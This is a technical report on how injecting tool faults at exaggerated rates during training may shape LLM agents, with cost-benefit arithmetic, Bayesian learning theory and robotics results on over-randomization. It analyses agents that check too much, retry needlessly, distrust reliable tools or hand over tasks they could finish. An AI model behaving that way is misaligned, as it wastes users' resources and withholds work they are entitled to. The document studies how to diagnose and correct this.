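# Training agents on exaggerated fault rates: over-randomization, excess caution and how to correct it

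## Injected faults and how often tools really fail

A tool-using agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling other software, such as a flight search, a customer database or a payment service. That software sometimes fails, as when a request times out, a server rejects requests or a database returns yesterday's stock level. Developers prepare agents for these failures by fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool call fail or corrupting its result during training or testing. Faults are uncommon in ordinary use, so developers tend to inject them more often than they expect users to encounter them.

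An agent trained on exaggerated fault rates gets practice at recovering from faults, but it may also come to act as if its tools were unreliable and spend effort checking and repeating calls that worked the first time. Engineers who train robots in simulation ran into a similar problem earlier. They call it over-randomization, which means varying training conditions more widely than is best for performance in actual use. For tool-using agents, the term also covers injecting faults more often than is best for that performance. Whether an injected rate is excessive depends partly on the deployment fault rate, the share of tool calls that fail in actual use, and figures for that rate are hard to find.

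### Agents, policies and rollouts

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the agent plans a trip with six search tools that query a local database. The model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it produces an itinerary. They first tuned their models on successful example runs, which averaged 9.2 tool calls, so ten calls is a reasonable round number for an episode (one task from start to finish).

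An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action. It is written π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the agent has seen and done so far. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) formally models tool use as a partially observable decision process. The true state includes the health of every service the agent might call, but the agent never sees that state directly, only the results that come back. It must infer from those results whether a tool is working, and how it interprets an odd result depends on what training has taught it to expect.

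In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring program assigns the outcome a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the choices in high-reward attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A common family of methods runs several rollouts of the same task and scores each one as (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

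Training on deliberately varied conditions came to this field from robotics. A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so engineers use a technique called domain randomization. They draw the simulator's textures, masses, friction and sensor noise at random from set ranges, hoping that the real world falls within them. Zhou and colleagues apply the technique to agents by analogy, replacing sensor noise with noisy text, visual clutter with distractor tools, and mismatched dynamics with temporary errors in an API (the interface through which one program calls another). In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) name the same robotics work as an inspiration for NoisyAgent, which trains agents on disturbed user requests and tool results.

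The analogy is imperfect because a robot's true friction could lie anywhere in the training range, while a working tool's true fault rate is probably near zero, at the bottom of any range a designer would choose to train on. The typical training episode may therefore look quite unlike the typical episode in use, even though the range includes the true rate.

### Kinds of fault

An explicit fault is visibly a failure, while a silent fault is a wrong, stale or partial result that looks normal. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) injects six explicit faults and three silent ones. The explicit faults are a timeout, a rate limit (the server refuses a request after receiving too many), a server error, rejected credentials, a garbled response, and schema drift, in which the tool rejects a call because its parameters have changed. The silent faults empty a critical field, report an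 old status such as "pending" for an order that has already arrived, or shift a number by 10 to 25%.

In the Bench2Robust simulation, an explicit fault stops the tool from running, while a silent fault lets it run and alters only the report, so repeating a call after a timeout is always safe there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which is significant. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a timeout alone does not prove that an operation failed to take effect. For example, a payment may have gone through before the connection dropped. An agent trained in the simulation could therefore learn to repeat calls after a timeout even where doing so is unsafe.

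Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault can clear on a retry, while a persistent fault lasts for the whole episode. The right response depends on the type of fault, and Bench2Robust designs its episodes around this distinction. In some episodes, the original approach works if the agent retries. In others, one tool is blocked throughout but an equivalent tool is available. In the rest, there is no working way to complete the task, and the agent should stop and hand it to a person.

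Tool faults need to be distinguished from errors that the agent causes by making a bad call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, repeats the list of seven errors that Kokane and colleagues compiled for ToolScan in 2024: too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, redundant repeat calls, invented function names and badly formatted output. All seven can occur when the tool is working properly. If the agent leaves out a required field, the tool will reject the call every time until the agent corrects it. Woo and colleagues call such errors fixable. They distinguish these from transient errors, where the agent should repeat the call if it is safe to do so, and from unrecoverable errors, such as a missing permission, where it should stop and tell the user. They label a fourth group, which includes missing files, ambiguous because no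 single response is right.

The line between tool faults and agent errors is blurred in places. Schema drift originates with the tool, but the agent has to change its call to fix it. A rate limit comes from the server, but the agent's own traffic may have triggered it. Agents can also produce their own version of the silent fault. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites an experiment in which models invented plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking the user. A working tool will return a correct result for such a call, but not for the request the user meant to make.

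Error logs mix agent mistakes with tool faults. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) analyses failed calls of both kinds. In some, the agent left out an address that a search tool required or tried to edit text that did not exist in the file. In others, a search service returned an error or a browser program was missing. Dividing the errors in such a log by the number of calls gives the combined failure rate of the agent and its tools.

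### Why designers exaggerate

If faults occur independently in each call with probability p, an episode of n calls contains no fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% fault rate, about 90% of ten-call episodes contain no fault (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), compared with about 0.6% at a 40% rate (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006).

A low fault rate is an even bigger problem in group-relative training, because a group needs at least two rollouts with faults to compare one that recovers with one that does not. Wu and colleagues use groups of eight. At a 1% fault rate with ten calls per rollout, about 45% of such groups would contain no faults, and only about 17% would contain two or more affected rollouts. If the 1% is split among nine kinds of fault, any particular kind rarely appears. The rollouts without faults still take as much computation as the useful ones.

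The model's lack of skill makes successful recoveries even rarer, and reinforcement learning can only reward recoveries that happen. Chen and colleagues say that random rollouts from an untrained base model rarely contain enough of them to learn from, so for Bench2Robust they give the model written recovery hints during training as well as a high fault rate. If a model recovers from one fault in five and 1% of its calls fail, fewer than 2% of its ten-call rollouts contain a recovery to reward.

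Tests use high fault rates for a different reason. Zhou and colleagues make the first tool call fail in every sample of their runtime-fault tests, so that each model faces the error at the same step and differences in timing don't affect the comparison. The 100% rate suits that purpose and was never meant to resemble deployment. Bench2Robust likewise describes its 40% rate as "not an estimate of real API failure rates". Wu and colleagues instead wanted to find out how much instability the training process itself could withstand.

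NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust both limit fault injection in some ways. Both use hybrid training, which mixes clean and fault-injected rollouts, and both start with mild conditions and make them harder as the model improves. NoisyAgent raises the noise once the gap in success between clean and noisy rollouts of the same tasks falls below five percentage points. These schedules adjust to what the model can handle, but neither uses the deployment fault rate.

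### The injected rates side by side

Studies count injected faults in different units, so comparing their percentages directly is misleading. For example, one percentage may be 40% of calls and another 50% of rollouts.

| Study | What share fails, and of what | Where | Kinds of fault and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (TravelPlanner) | 0–10% of tool calls | Training only; the final test has no faults | One explicit message that the tool is not available |
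| Chen and colleagues (Bench2Robust) | 40% of tool calls in injected rollouts: 26% explicit, 14% silent | Training and testing; half of training rollouts are clean | At most five random faults per episode, and two in a row on one tool; blocked tools come on top |
| Chen and colleagues (NoisyAgent) | Up to 50% of rollouts | Training; tests with and without noise | Errors, truncated results, misleading results, padded results; frequency within a rollout rises with the schedule |
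| Zhou and colleagues (AgentRobustBench) | The first tool call of every runtime-fault sample (100%) | Testing only | One transient explicit fault, of six types |

The 40% rate for Bench2Robust overstates how often the model encounters faults over a whole training run. Eight of every sixteen rollouts are clean, so if clean and injected rollouts are of similar length, random faults affect at most about a fifth of all calls. The cap on faults per episode lowers the share further in long episodes. A cap of five limits faults to 20% of calls in a 25-call episode, and the cap is two in the first two phases of training.

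Persistent faults, however, add to the exaggeration, because blocked tools do not count towards the cap. By the last phase of the Bench2Robust schedule, 45% of training scenarios block one route and leave an alternative, and another 25% block every route, so some tool is permanently down in 70% of scenarios. This is arguably a larger exaggeration than the 40% per-call rate, which does not reflect it.

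At the other end, Wu and colleagues injected faults into at most 10% of calls, which leaves about 35% of ten-call episodes without a fault. Their 5% setting leaves about 60% without one. These rates are fairly low, and it is not obvious that they exaggerate real failure rates.

NoisyAgent's noise can't be converted into a per-call fault rate, because the frequency of faults within a noisy rollout changes during training. Some of the noise also isn't a fault in the usual sense. For example, a padded tool result contains correct information surrounded by needless detail, so the agent has to ignore the excess but has no error to recover from. The noisy half may also include perturbed user requests.

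### What measurements of real use show

The nearest production figure is for calls to language models rather than tools. *State of AI Engineering*, from the monitoring company Datadog, draws on telemetry from more than a thousand of the company's customers. In February 2026, 5% of their model calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors were rate limits. In March the error rate was 2%, and almost a third of the errors were rate limits. Rate-limit errors therefore fell from about 3% of model calls to somewhat over 0.5% within a month, while all other errors together fell from 2% to a little under 1.5%.

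These figures count only explicit errors. They also cover failed calls to the model itself, which the policy never observes as tool results because no model is running to react to them. A tool that reads a local database might fail much less often, and one that scrapes public websites might fail much more often. Still, the figures give an order of magnitude for a busy commercial service over a network. A tool that met an availability target of 99.9% would fail on about one call in a thousand, but providers may miss their targets, and they may not count a rate-limited customer as an outage.

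In Bench2Robust's injected rollouts, 26% of calls receive an explicit fault, which is five to thirteen times a failure rate of 2 to 5%. The gap is smaller for rate limits, which Bench2Robust injects on 5% of calls and Datadog's customers saw on 3% of model calls in February. The 5% setting of Wu and colleagues matches Datadog's total failure rate for that month.

Average fault rates are hard to compare because real faults cluster and because software between the tool and the model may hide some of them. Datadog attributes rate-limit errors to bursts in traffic, which exhaust quotas shared across an organization and lead to retries that add to the load. Faults that arrive in bursts violate the assumption of independence behind 0.99¹⁰. At the same average rate, more episodes contain no faults, while others contain several. Woo and colleagues note that LangChain, a framework for building agents,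 provides components that retry failed tool calls. If such a component retries once, and if faults are transient and independent, a 2% fault rate at the tool falls to 0.04% in the results that the model sees. The policy can therefore encounter far fewer faults in deployment than the tool's record shows.

Studies of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which language-model applications find and call tools, test whether published tool servers work at all. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 locally installed servers from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, 37.5% failed it, 13.3% needed credentials and two packages were unavailable. In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, 66.7% started. Because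 a temporary fault on the single attempt counted as a failure, 48.8% is a lower bound on the share of servers that could ever start.

The share of servers that do not start is a poor guide to the share of calls that fail in use, because developers who install a dead server will normally notice and remove it before any user is involved. It is more relevant to agents that choose their own tools from an open registry, where persistent faults could be common. Afsar also cites Padilla's audit of internet-facing MCP servers, in which 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between measurement runs. Missing tools may therefore be common among servers that no developer has screened, which makes Bench2Robust's blocked tools seem less far-fetched.

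Afsar found no fatal errors in the parameter definitions of the 2,766 tools advertised by the servers that did start. But 58.8% of those tools had none of the optional labels indicating whether a call only reads data or can be safely repeated. If a call to one of these tools times out, the agent has no label to show whether a retry might duplicate an action.

How often servers rewrite their descriptions is a distant proxy for schema drift. Bharti, whose work Afsar summarizes, followed 19,099 servers for about 89 days and found that only 8.6% did so. Either the description or the parameters can change without the other, so this figure isn't a rate of schema drift, but it does suggest that most published interfaces go unchanged for months.

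Bug reports show which faults occur but not how often. Zhou and colleagues tie each of their fault types to a verified issue on the code-hosting site GitHub or to a published study. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) sorts reported issues by type, with 63 under tool call and execution and one under server infrastructure. Neither collection includes the total number of calls, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. A defect that breaks one call in ten may yield a single report, just like one that breaks one call in a million. The low infrastructure count probably reflects what people file as bugs more than how rarely servers go down, since an outage that ends by itself leaves nothing in the code to fix.

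None of these measurements covers silent faults. Error telemetry can hardly detect them, because a wrong value returned with a success code looks like a success. Measuring their rate would require checking a sample of each tool's production calls against an independent source of truth. Bench2Robust injects silent faults on 14% of calls in its noisy rollouts, and without the cap on faults, about 78% of ten-call episodes would contain at least one. The injected rate may be far above the real one, and very likely is for a well-kept database, but this is less clear for web search results, cached prices or inventories that several systems update. The claim that injected rates far exceed real ones has reasonable but indirect support for explicit faults at Bench2Robust's level, and no measured support for silent faults.

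### What the exaggeration might teach

Critics of heavy fault injection suspect that it leaves agents with three habits. Each suspicion can be stated as a difference between two copies of the same base model when both run with working tools. One copy is trained with injected faults and the other only on clean rollouts, with everything else kept equal.

The fault-trained copy would be checking too much if it made more calls only to confirm earlier results, without completing more tasks correctly. Counting checks isn't enough to show this, because a check is excessive only when its expected benefit is too small to justify the extra time and compute. The extra checks are not excessive if they catch enough of the agent's own mistakes to be worth making.

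An agent that retries too much would repeat identical calls after a successful result, or after an error that retrying cannot fix. The second case also occurs in tests without injected faults, because agents make bad calls even when every tool works. An agent that has learned to treat every error as temporary will resend a call with a missing field instead of filling the field in.

Distrust of reliable tools is the hardest of the habits to observe, because an agent may check a result and then accept it. The evidence would be an agent setting aside correct results by switching to another tool after the first one answered, asking the user for a fact that the database just supplied, or handing over a task it could have finished. An agent that met only explicit errors in training, as in the TravelPlanner experiment, has had no reason to doubt a result that looks normal. Distrust, if it appears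 at all, should therefore be strongest in agents trained on silent faults, whose real frequency is unknown.

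## Theory: when a policy tuned to frequent faults is wrong for rare ones

Whether an agent checks too much depends on costs as well as on fault rates. Suppose a tool has just returned a result that looks normal. Let p be the chance that the result is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong result, and c the cost of the check. An agent that goes ahead without checking expects to lose pL. An agent that checks pays c, and it still loses L when the result is wrong and the check misses the error, so its expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is the cheaper option when

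p · d · L > c

and the break-even fault rate is therefore c/(dL). This assumes that an error caught in time costs nothing to repair. If repair is expensive, L should be only the part of the loss that catching the error avoids.

Take a perfect check (d = 1) that costs one unit, and a missed fault that costs 20. The break-even rate is 1/20, or 5%. Over 50 calls the expected costs are:

| Chance that a result is wrong | Check every call | Check no calls |
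|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 400 |

Checking every call is the right policy when the fault rate is 40%, but not when it is 1%. An agent that learned to check everything at 40% and kept doing so at 1% would lose 50 units instead of 10.

Exaggerating the fault rate does harm only if the break-even rate lies between the deployment rate and the training rate. If a wrong result would send a large payment to the wrong account, L might be 1,000 and the break-even rate 0.1%, so the agent should check at either rate. If L is 2, the break-even rate is 50%, and checking isn't worthwhile at either rate. A poor check, such as repeating a query to the same stale database, has a d close to zero and isn't worthwhile at any fault rate.

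A needless check wastes at most c, which is one unit per call here, while skipping checks at a 40% fault rate wastes seven. A designer who doesn't know the deployment rate therefore has a reason to overestimate it. If there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the average is 5.9%, which is high enough that an agent that cannot learn from experience should check everything.

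Because p and L appear only as a product, raising p from 1% to 40% in training has the same effect on the decision to check as multiplying the loss from a missed fault by 40. The training value of c is the penalty the reward applies to each check. If the scoring program grades only the final answer and extra calls carry no penalty, c is zero. The best policy then makes every check that has any chance of finding an error, even at a 1% fault rate, so lowering the injected rate would not remove that incentive.

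### Explicit faults and silent faults

The rule applies to results that might be wrong. After an explicit fault, the agent already knows that the call failed and has to decide whether to retry. If q is the chance that the fault is transient, G the gain from a successful retry and r the penalty for retrying, the agent should retry when qG > r. This condition depends on the share of faults that are transient, not on the overall fault rate. That share stays the same if the designer multiplies the rates of transient and persistent faults by the same factor.

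The overall fault rate does have a small effect, because a retry can run into a new fault and because repeated failures are evidence that the tool is down. Suppose that 1% of tools are down for the whole episode and that working tools fail on 1% of calls. The chance that the tool is down is about 50% after one failure and 99% after two in a row. If both rates are 40% instead, the chances are about 63% and 81%. In both cases, a sensible agent retries once if retrying is safe and uses few resources, and then looks for another route.

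Changing the mix of faults does more damage. If working tools fail on 40% of calls but only 1% of tools are down, a tool that fails twice in a row has only a 6% chance of being down. An agent trained on that mix would keep calling a dead service. Bench2Robust, which has many blocked tools, could instead teach agents to give up too early. Its random faults never hit one tool more than twice in a row, so a third failure always means the tool is blocked. An agent that learned this pattern might abandon a real service during a rate limit that lasts longer than three attempts.

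When a result looks normal, the agent can judge whether it hides a silent fault only by how often normal-looking results are wrong, and an exaggerated fault rate directly inflates that estimate. At Bench2Robust's injected rates (26% explicit, 14% silent), about 19% of normal-looking results are wrong (0.14/0.74), almost four times the break-even rate in the example.

Clues in the result itself can reduce the agent's dependence on the base rate. Suppose an odd-looking price is ten times as likely when the tool is faulty as when it is working. By Bayes' rule, such a price raises a 1% chance of error to about 9%, which is enough to justify a check. An agent with accurate expectations would still check surprising results from a reliable tool, but not unsurprising ones.

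### Learning the fault rate during an episode

An agent with memory can start by assuming that each tool has the average fault rate from training, then revise that estimate as results come in. How fast it should revise the estimate depends on how the fault rate varied between training episodes, which the average does not show.

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this variation. Suppose the designer draws each episode's fault rate from a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose mean is a/(a + b). After an agent has verified n correct results and f faulty ones, its best estimate of the rate is

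(a + f) / (a + b + n + f).

Beta(4, 6) and Beta(0.4, 0.6) both have a mean fault rate of 40%. Under Beta(4, 6), most episodes have fault rates fairly close to 40%. After n correct results and no faults, the estimated fault rate is 4/(10 + n), which falls below 5% after 71 correct results. Under Beta(0.4, 0.6), most tools either work nearly all the time or fail nearly all the time, so a few correct results are strong evidence that a tool is reliable. The estimate is 0.4/(1 + n), which falls below 5% after eight correct results.

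In a ten-call episode, an agent with the Beta(4, 6) prior would check every call, since it stops checking only when its estimated fault rate falls below 5%, and ten correct results only lower that estimate to 20%. Over 50 calls to a tool with a true fault rate of 1%, it would still check every call, for a total loss of 50 units. An agent with the Beta(0.4, 0.6) prior would usually check eight calls and trust the other 42, for an expected loss of about 16 units. For either agent, each fault found adds 19 to the number of correct results needed to bring the estimate below 5%.

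These counts assume that the agent values each check only for its benefit to the current call. A check also gives information about the tool that helps with later calls, so an agent that plans ahead should keep checking a little longer, especially early in a long task.

If every training episode has the same fault rate, the agent has no reason to update its estimate of that rate. At a 40% rate, for example, the best policy in training is to treat 100 successful calls in a row as luck and still put the chance of a fault on the next call at 40%.

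Silent faults complicate this further, because the agent learns nothing from them unless someone checks. Only verified results count towards the 71 or the eight. An agent that initially distrusts a tool has to spend effort on checks before it can learn that the tool is good. If it initially trusts the tool, it may never find out that the tool is bad unless a later contradiction or a user complaint reveals the error.

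Visible errors can provide some of the missing evidence if the two kinds of fault occur together. In Bench2Robust's hybrid training they do, because only the injected half of the rollouts contains either kind. Ignoring its caps and blocked tools, an ideal learner would infer which half it was in from the explicit faults alone. After four calls in a row without a visible error, the chance that the latest result is silently wrong would be about 4.4%, which is low enough to stop checking. A single timeout, however, would show that the rollout was an injected one and raise that chance to 19% for every later result that looked normal. At an explicit fault rate of 2%, about 18% of ten-call episodes in real use contain at least one visible error. Hybrid training could therefore produce an agent that works efficiently until the first ordinary timeout and then checks everything. This is a prediction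 from the arithmetic. The behaviour would not show up in a test with tools that never fail.

### Why training might produce this kind of learning

Work on meta-learning gives a reason to expect agents to learn something like the beta formula, even though nobody programs it into them. Meta-learning means training a system on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyses systems that adapt through memory alone, with their weights fixed after training. The trainer draws a hidden parameter θ from a distribution P(θ), lets the system interact with the resulting task, and scores it without revealing θ. The system can do well on average only by inferring what it needs to know about θ from the history of the interaction. The strategy with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian one, with P(θ)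 as its prior (its expectation before it has seen any evidence).

Ortega and colleagues' simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias, which is mathematically the same problem as a tool with an unknown fault rate. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (number of heads + 1)/(number of tosses + 2), which is the beta formula with a = b = 1. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, and its internal states formed a pattern that closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

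Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the claim in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Ten were prediction tasks. Four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the one it picks. The bandits are closer to the checking problem because both require the agent to give something up to get information. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. In the paper's illustrated examples, networks trained on 20-step episodes kept behaving this way for 30 steps.

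If the result carries over to tool use, the distribution of injected faults becomes the agent's prior. An agent trained on exaggerated fault rates would then reason well from a false prior. Ortega and colleagues suggest using this effect deliberately, by changing the distribution of training tasks to change the attitude to risk that the system learns. They would want an agent trained in an imperfect simulator to explore the real world cautiously.

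*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) found that meta-learning produces an agent that adapts in some settings and one with fixed, hard-coded behaviour in others. Fixed behaviour is best when the environment never varies, or when the agent's lifetime is too short for it to benefit from adapting. Training with a single injected fault rate meets the first condition. Ten-call episodes with rates drawn from Beta(4, 6) come close to the second, since good results rarely accumulate fast enough to change the decision. In either case, "always check" is a good policy in training, so the agent has no incentive to learn when to stop checking, and it would still lack that skill if it were given 100 calls in deployment.

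### Average-case training and its guarantees

Theorists have also asked how much a policy loses when it moves from randomized training to a single real environment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, represent the simulator as a set of possible environments, one of which is the real one. At the start of each episode the trainer draws an environment M from a distribution ν over the set, without telling the agent which one it is. Domain randomization then looks for the policy with the best average value:

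π_DR = arg max over π of E_{M∼ν}[V^π(M)]

Here V^π(M) is the expected total reward of policy π in M. The sim-to-real gap is the optimal policy's value in the real environment minus the value of π_DR there.

The gap is at most on the order of H, the number of steps in an episode. For a finite set of environments, Chen and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than about √H, so the average loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. If every pair of environments differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only with a power of log H, because the agent can identify its environment quickly and then act optimally. They also prove that without this clear difference, no policy can avoid a gap of order √H in the hardest cases.

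These results depend on memory. A policy that ignores its history cannot work out which environment it is in, so in the worst case it keeps losing at the same rate however long the episode lasts. In the checking example, such a policy checks all 50 calls regardless of what the first 49 showed. Some robots use memory to adapt in a similar way, and the experiments in the next section show how much this helps.

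The guarantees depend on conditions that tool use may not meet, such as the agent always being able to get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to the episode length H. An agent that has sent a duplicate payment or deleted a file may be unable to return to its earlier state. The guarantees are also weak for short episodes. For a finite set of M environments, the main bound is proportional to D√(M³H log(MH)), where D is the bound on travel time between states. With two environments, 50 steps and D = 1, this expression is about 43 before any constant, while the largest possible gap is about 50. The theorem therefore guarantees little for tasks of ten or even 50 calls.

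For infinite sets, such as all fault rates between 0 and 100%, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. To see why, suppose some policy loses at most C in every environment. The domain-randomized policy does at least as well on average, so its average loss is also at most C. But all of that loss could fall in the environments close to the real one, and if these make up a share ν of training, the loss there could be as large as C/ν.

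Because of this division, over-randomization loosens the bound. Suppose that "close to the real one" means a fault rate below 1%. Under Beta(0.4, 0.6), about 12% of training episodes qualify, so the division multiplies the bound by about eight. Under Beta(4, 6), about one episode in a million qualifies, and the bound becomes too large to be useful. If half of all rollouts are clean, and clean rollouts are close enough to real use, the factor is two. With a fixed rate of 40%, the real environment is not in the set, and the theorem does not apply. A large bound doesn't prove a large loss, but it means that good average performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance with reliable tools.

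### Worst-case training

In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) make this weakness their main objection to the earlier result. When an environment has many continuous parameters, uniform randomization almost never draws values close to the real ones. Performance then "depends crucially" on the chosen distribution, and choosing it well takes strong prior knowledge of the real environment. The same problem arises for an agent with ten tools. If the designer draws each tool's fault rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 40%, the chance that all ten are below 1% is about one in 10¹⁶.

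Hu and colleagues propose a worst-case objective instead. Training minimizes the largest difference, across all environments in the set, between the policy's cost and the lowest cost achievable in that environment. The objective contains no probabilities, so the designer does not have to choose a distribution. For linear systems with noisy observations, they prove that the gap again grows as about √H and that no policy can do fundamentally better. Their analysis still requires the real environment to be in the set.

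The checking example shows how the objectives differ. Suppose the fault rate is either 1% or 40% and the agent has no memory.

- **Average cost:** the agent should check every call if the 40% environment makes up more than about 10% of training, and no calls otherwise.
- **Worst-case cost:** the agent should check every call, because that caps the cost at one unit per call.
- **Worst-case difference from the best policy**, the criterion of Hu and colleagues: the agent should check about 90% of calls at random. It then loses about 0.7 units per call relative to the best policy in either environment.

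Worst-case training therefore does not cure excess caution in this example. The designer no longer has to choose weights, but the result depends on the highest fault rate in the range. Extending the range to 80% raises the share of calls to check to about 95%, however unlikely a tool with that fault rate is. Average-case training at least lets the designer give reliable tools more influence, either by drawing them more often or by applying importance weights to the rollouts.

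### How spread and data affect the choice

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller from limited measurements of the real system. It studies linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard test case in control theory. Certainty equivalence treats the best estimate of the system as exact. Robust control guards against the worst case within a confidence region around that estimate. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a distribution centred on the estimate.

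With plenty of data, certainty equivalence achieves the best possible rate of improvement, and so does domain randomization if the randomization narrows as data accumulate. The bound for robust control is weaker, and Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that its conservatism makes this unavoidable. With little data, certainty equivalence can fail disastrously because it treats a poor estimate as correct. In one of their examples, an unstable system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, but the estimate of that factor is 1.01. A controller designed for 1.01 is too weak to stabilize the real system, and the cost becomes infinite. In simulations of a system with three state variables, both robust control and domain randomization achieved stability with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomization later improved faster than robust control.

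Their bound on the excess cost of domain randomization includes a term that grows with the variance of the randomization, weighted by how sensitive the cost is to each parameter. Randomizing more widely therefore adds to the excess cost even when the distribution is centred on a good estimate. They recommend randomizing over the confidence region, which is as wide as the available data justify and shrinks as more data arrive.

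The theorem's penalty for spread does not apply directly to a single decision about whether to check. The expected loss pL is linear in the fault rate p, so an agent without memory responds only to the average rate, and spreading the rates evenly around the true average does no harm. Shifting the average does. Injecting faults at 40% mostly shifts the average, while the theorem covers only distributions centred on the estimate. The general advice still seems sound, since developers who measure their tools can justify a narrower range of fault rates than those who do not.

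### Language models begin with expectations

The meta-learning results describe networks that learn everything about their tasks from the training distribution. But a language model has already learned a lot about software from text such as error messages, outage reports and manuals before it encounters its first injected fault. Its initial estimate of how often a tool fails probably depends on the tool's name and description, and may be higher or lower than the rate the designer chooses.

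In theory, enough training would remove the influence of this starting point. Ortega and colleagues assume that training reaches the minimum of its objective, which they call "a very strong assumption" even for their own systems. Reinforcement learning on a language model is usually much shorter than pretraining and may stop well before that minimum. The trained agent's expectations would then fall somewhere between those it started with and the injected distribution. If pretraining left the model too trusting, an injected rate of 40% might bring it closer to the right level of caution. If the model was already cautious, the same rate would move it further from that level. The beta calculations show which way training pushes a model, but they can't predict how far a particular model will move.

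The experiments of Mikulik and colleagues don't settle the question, since they used small networks trained from scratch on simple tasks. They note that in more complex cases the network may be unable to implement the best policy, or training may fail to converge to it. Memory capacity is probably a lesser obstacle for language models, which can usually reread the whole episode in their context. But a model that can see its past calls may not use them to estimate a fault rate. Unless the developer stores the record of those calls between tasks, the estimate also restarts from the prior with each task, so all 71 correct results would have to come from one task.

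Episode length is another source of doubt. Ortega and colleagues warn that behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalizes. If an agent is trained on ten-call tasks and then used for 200 calls, 190 of them are beyond the length it was trained on.

An experiment could test whether a fault-trained model adapts to evidence or checks out of habit by giving it working tools and varying the number of verified correct results already in its context. If the model adapts as the theory describes, it should check less as correct results accumulate, and the speed of the decline would show how firmly it expects faults. If its rate of checking stays flat and above that of a copy trained only on clean rollouts, that would point to a fixed habit. A correction at deployment, such as stating the tool's true fault rate, could help a model that weighs evidence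 but would do little for one that checks out of habit.

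## Robot experiments on randomization that is too wide

Most of the direct evidence on over-randomization comes from robotics, because engineers can train the same controller on several ranges of simulated conditions and then run every version on one robot. Roboticists usually call a policy trained on too wide a range "conservative", but they use the word for several different failures. Only some of these match the theory, in which a policy suits its training conditions but not the real ones.

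### Speed and accuracy lost to wide ranges

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained two policies to make a four-legged robot called Laikago trot. One was trained in a fixed simulator, and the other in a simulator that randomized mass, inertia, motor stiffness and control latency (the delay between a command and the motor's response). The policy from the fixed simulator reached 1.1 m/s and the randomized one 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot.

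The randomization that slowed the policy brought little benefit. Training latency ranged up to 20 ms, but the robot's real latency is below 4 ms, and the trotting policy trained without randomization already tolerated 16 ms on the robot. When Xie and colleagues randomized latency alone, the limit rose to 32 ms, which would help a robot with a slow control loop but not this one. They recommend randomizing only the parameters that the simulator is known to get badly wrong.

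They also compared robustness in two weaker designs, a pacing gait without a velocity estimate and a trot with stiff motors. In simulation, they increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay upright for ten seconds. For the pacing gait, randomization raised the tolerable latency from 12 to 38 ms but cut the extra mass the robot could carry from 18 to 9 kg and the sideways push it could withstand from 22 to 13 N. The robot got worse at carrying extra mass even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. The stiff-motor trot showed a similar pattern, with more scatter between training runs. Neither design worked on the real robot, with or without randomization, so these figures are weaker evidence about good controllers than the loss of speed is.

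Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the loss in performance at several randomization widths on two racing quadcopters, a 3-inch model and a 5-inch model with about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio. For each drone they trained specialist policies, multiplying every parameter in its simulation by a random factor within 0, 10, 20 or 30% of one. They also trained one general policy on ranges broad enough to include both drones. Each policy then flew a figure-eight course of gates three times, for 12 seconds each. The table gives the averages for mean speed and gates passed.

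| Training range | 3-inch drone | 5-inch drone |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, no randomization | Failed after 5 to 7 gates | Failed after 8 to 13 gates |
| Specialist, ±10% | 7.10 m/s, 39 gates | 8.66 m/s, 46 gates |
| Specialist, ±20% | 6.55 m/s, 35 gates | 8.14 m/s, 48 gates |
| Specialist, ±30% | 6.36 m/s, 37 gates | 7.00 m/s, 42 gates |
| General policy | 6.36 m/s, 31 gates | 7.82 m/s, 46 gates |

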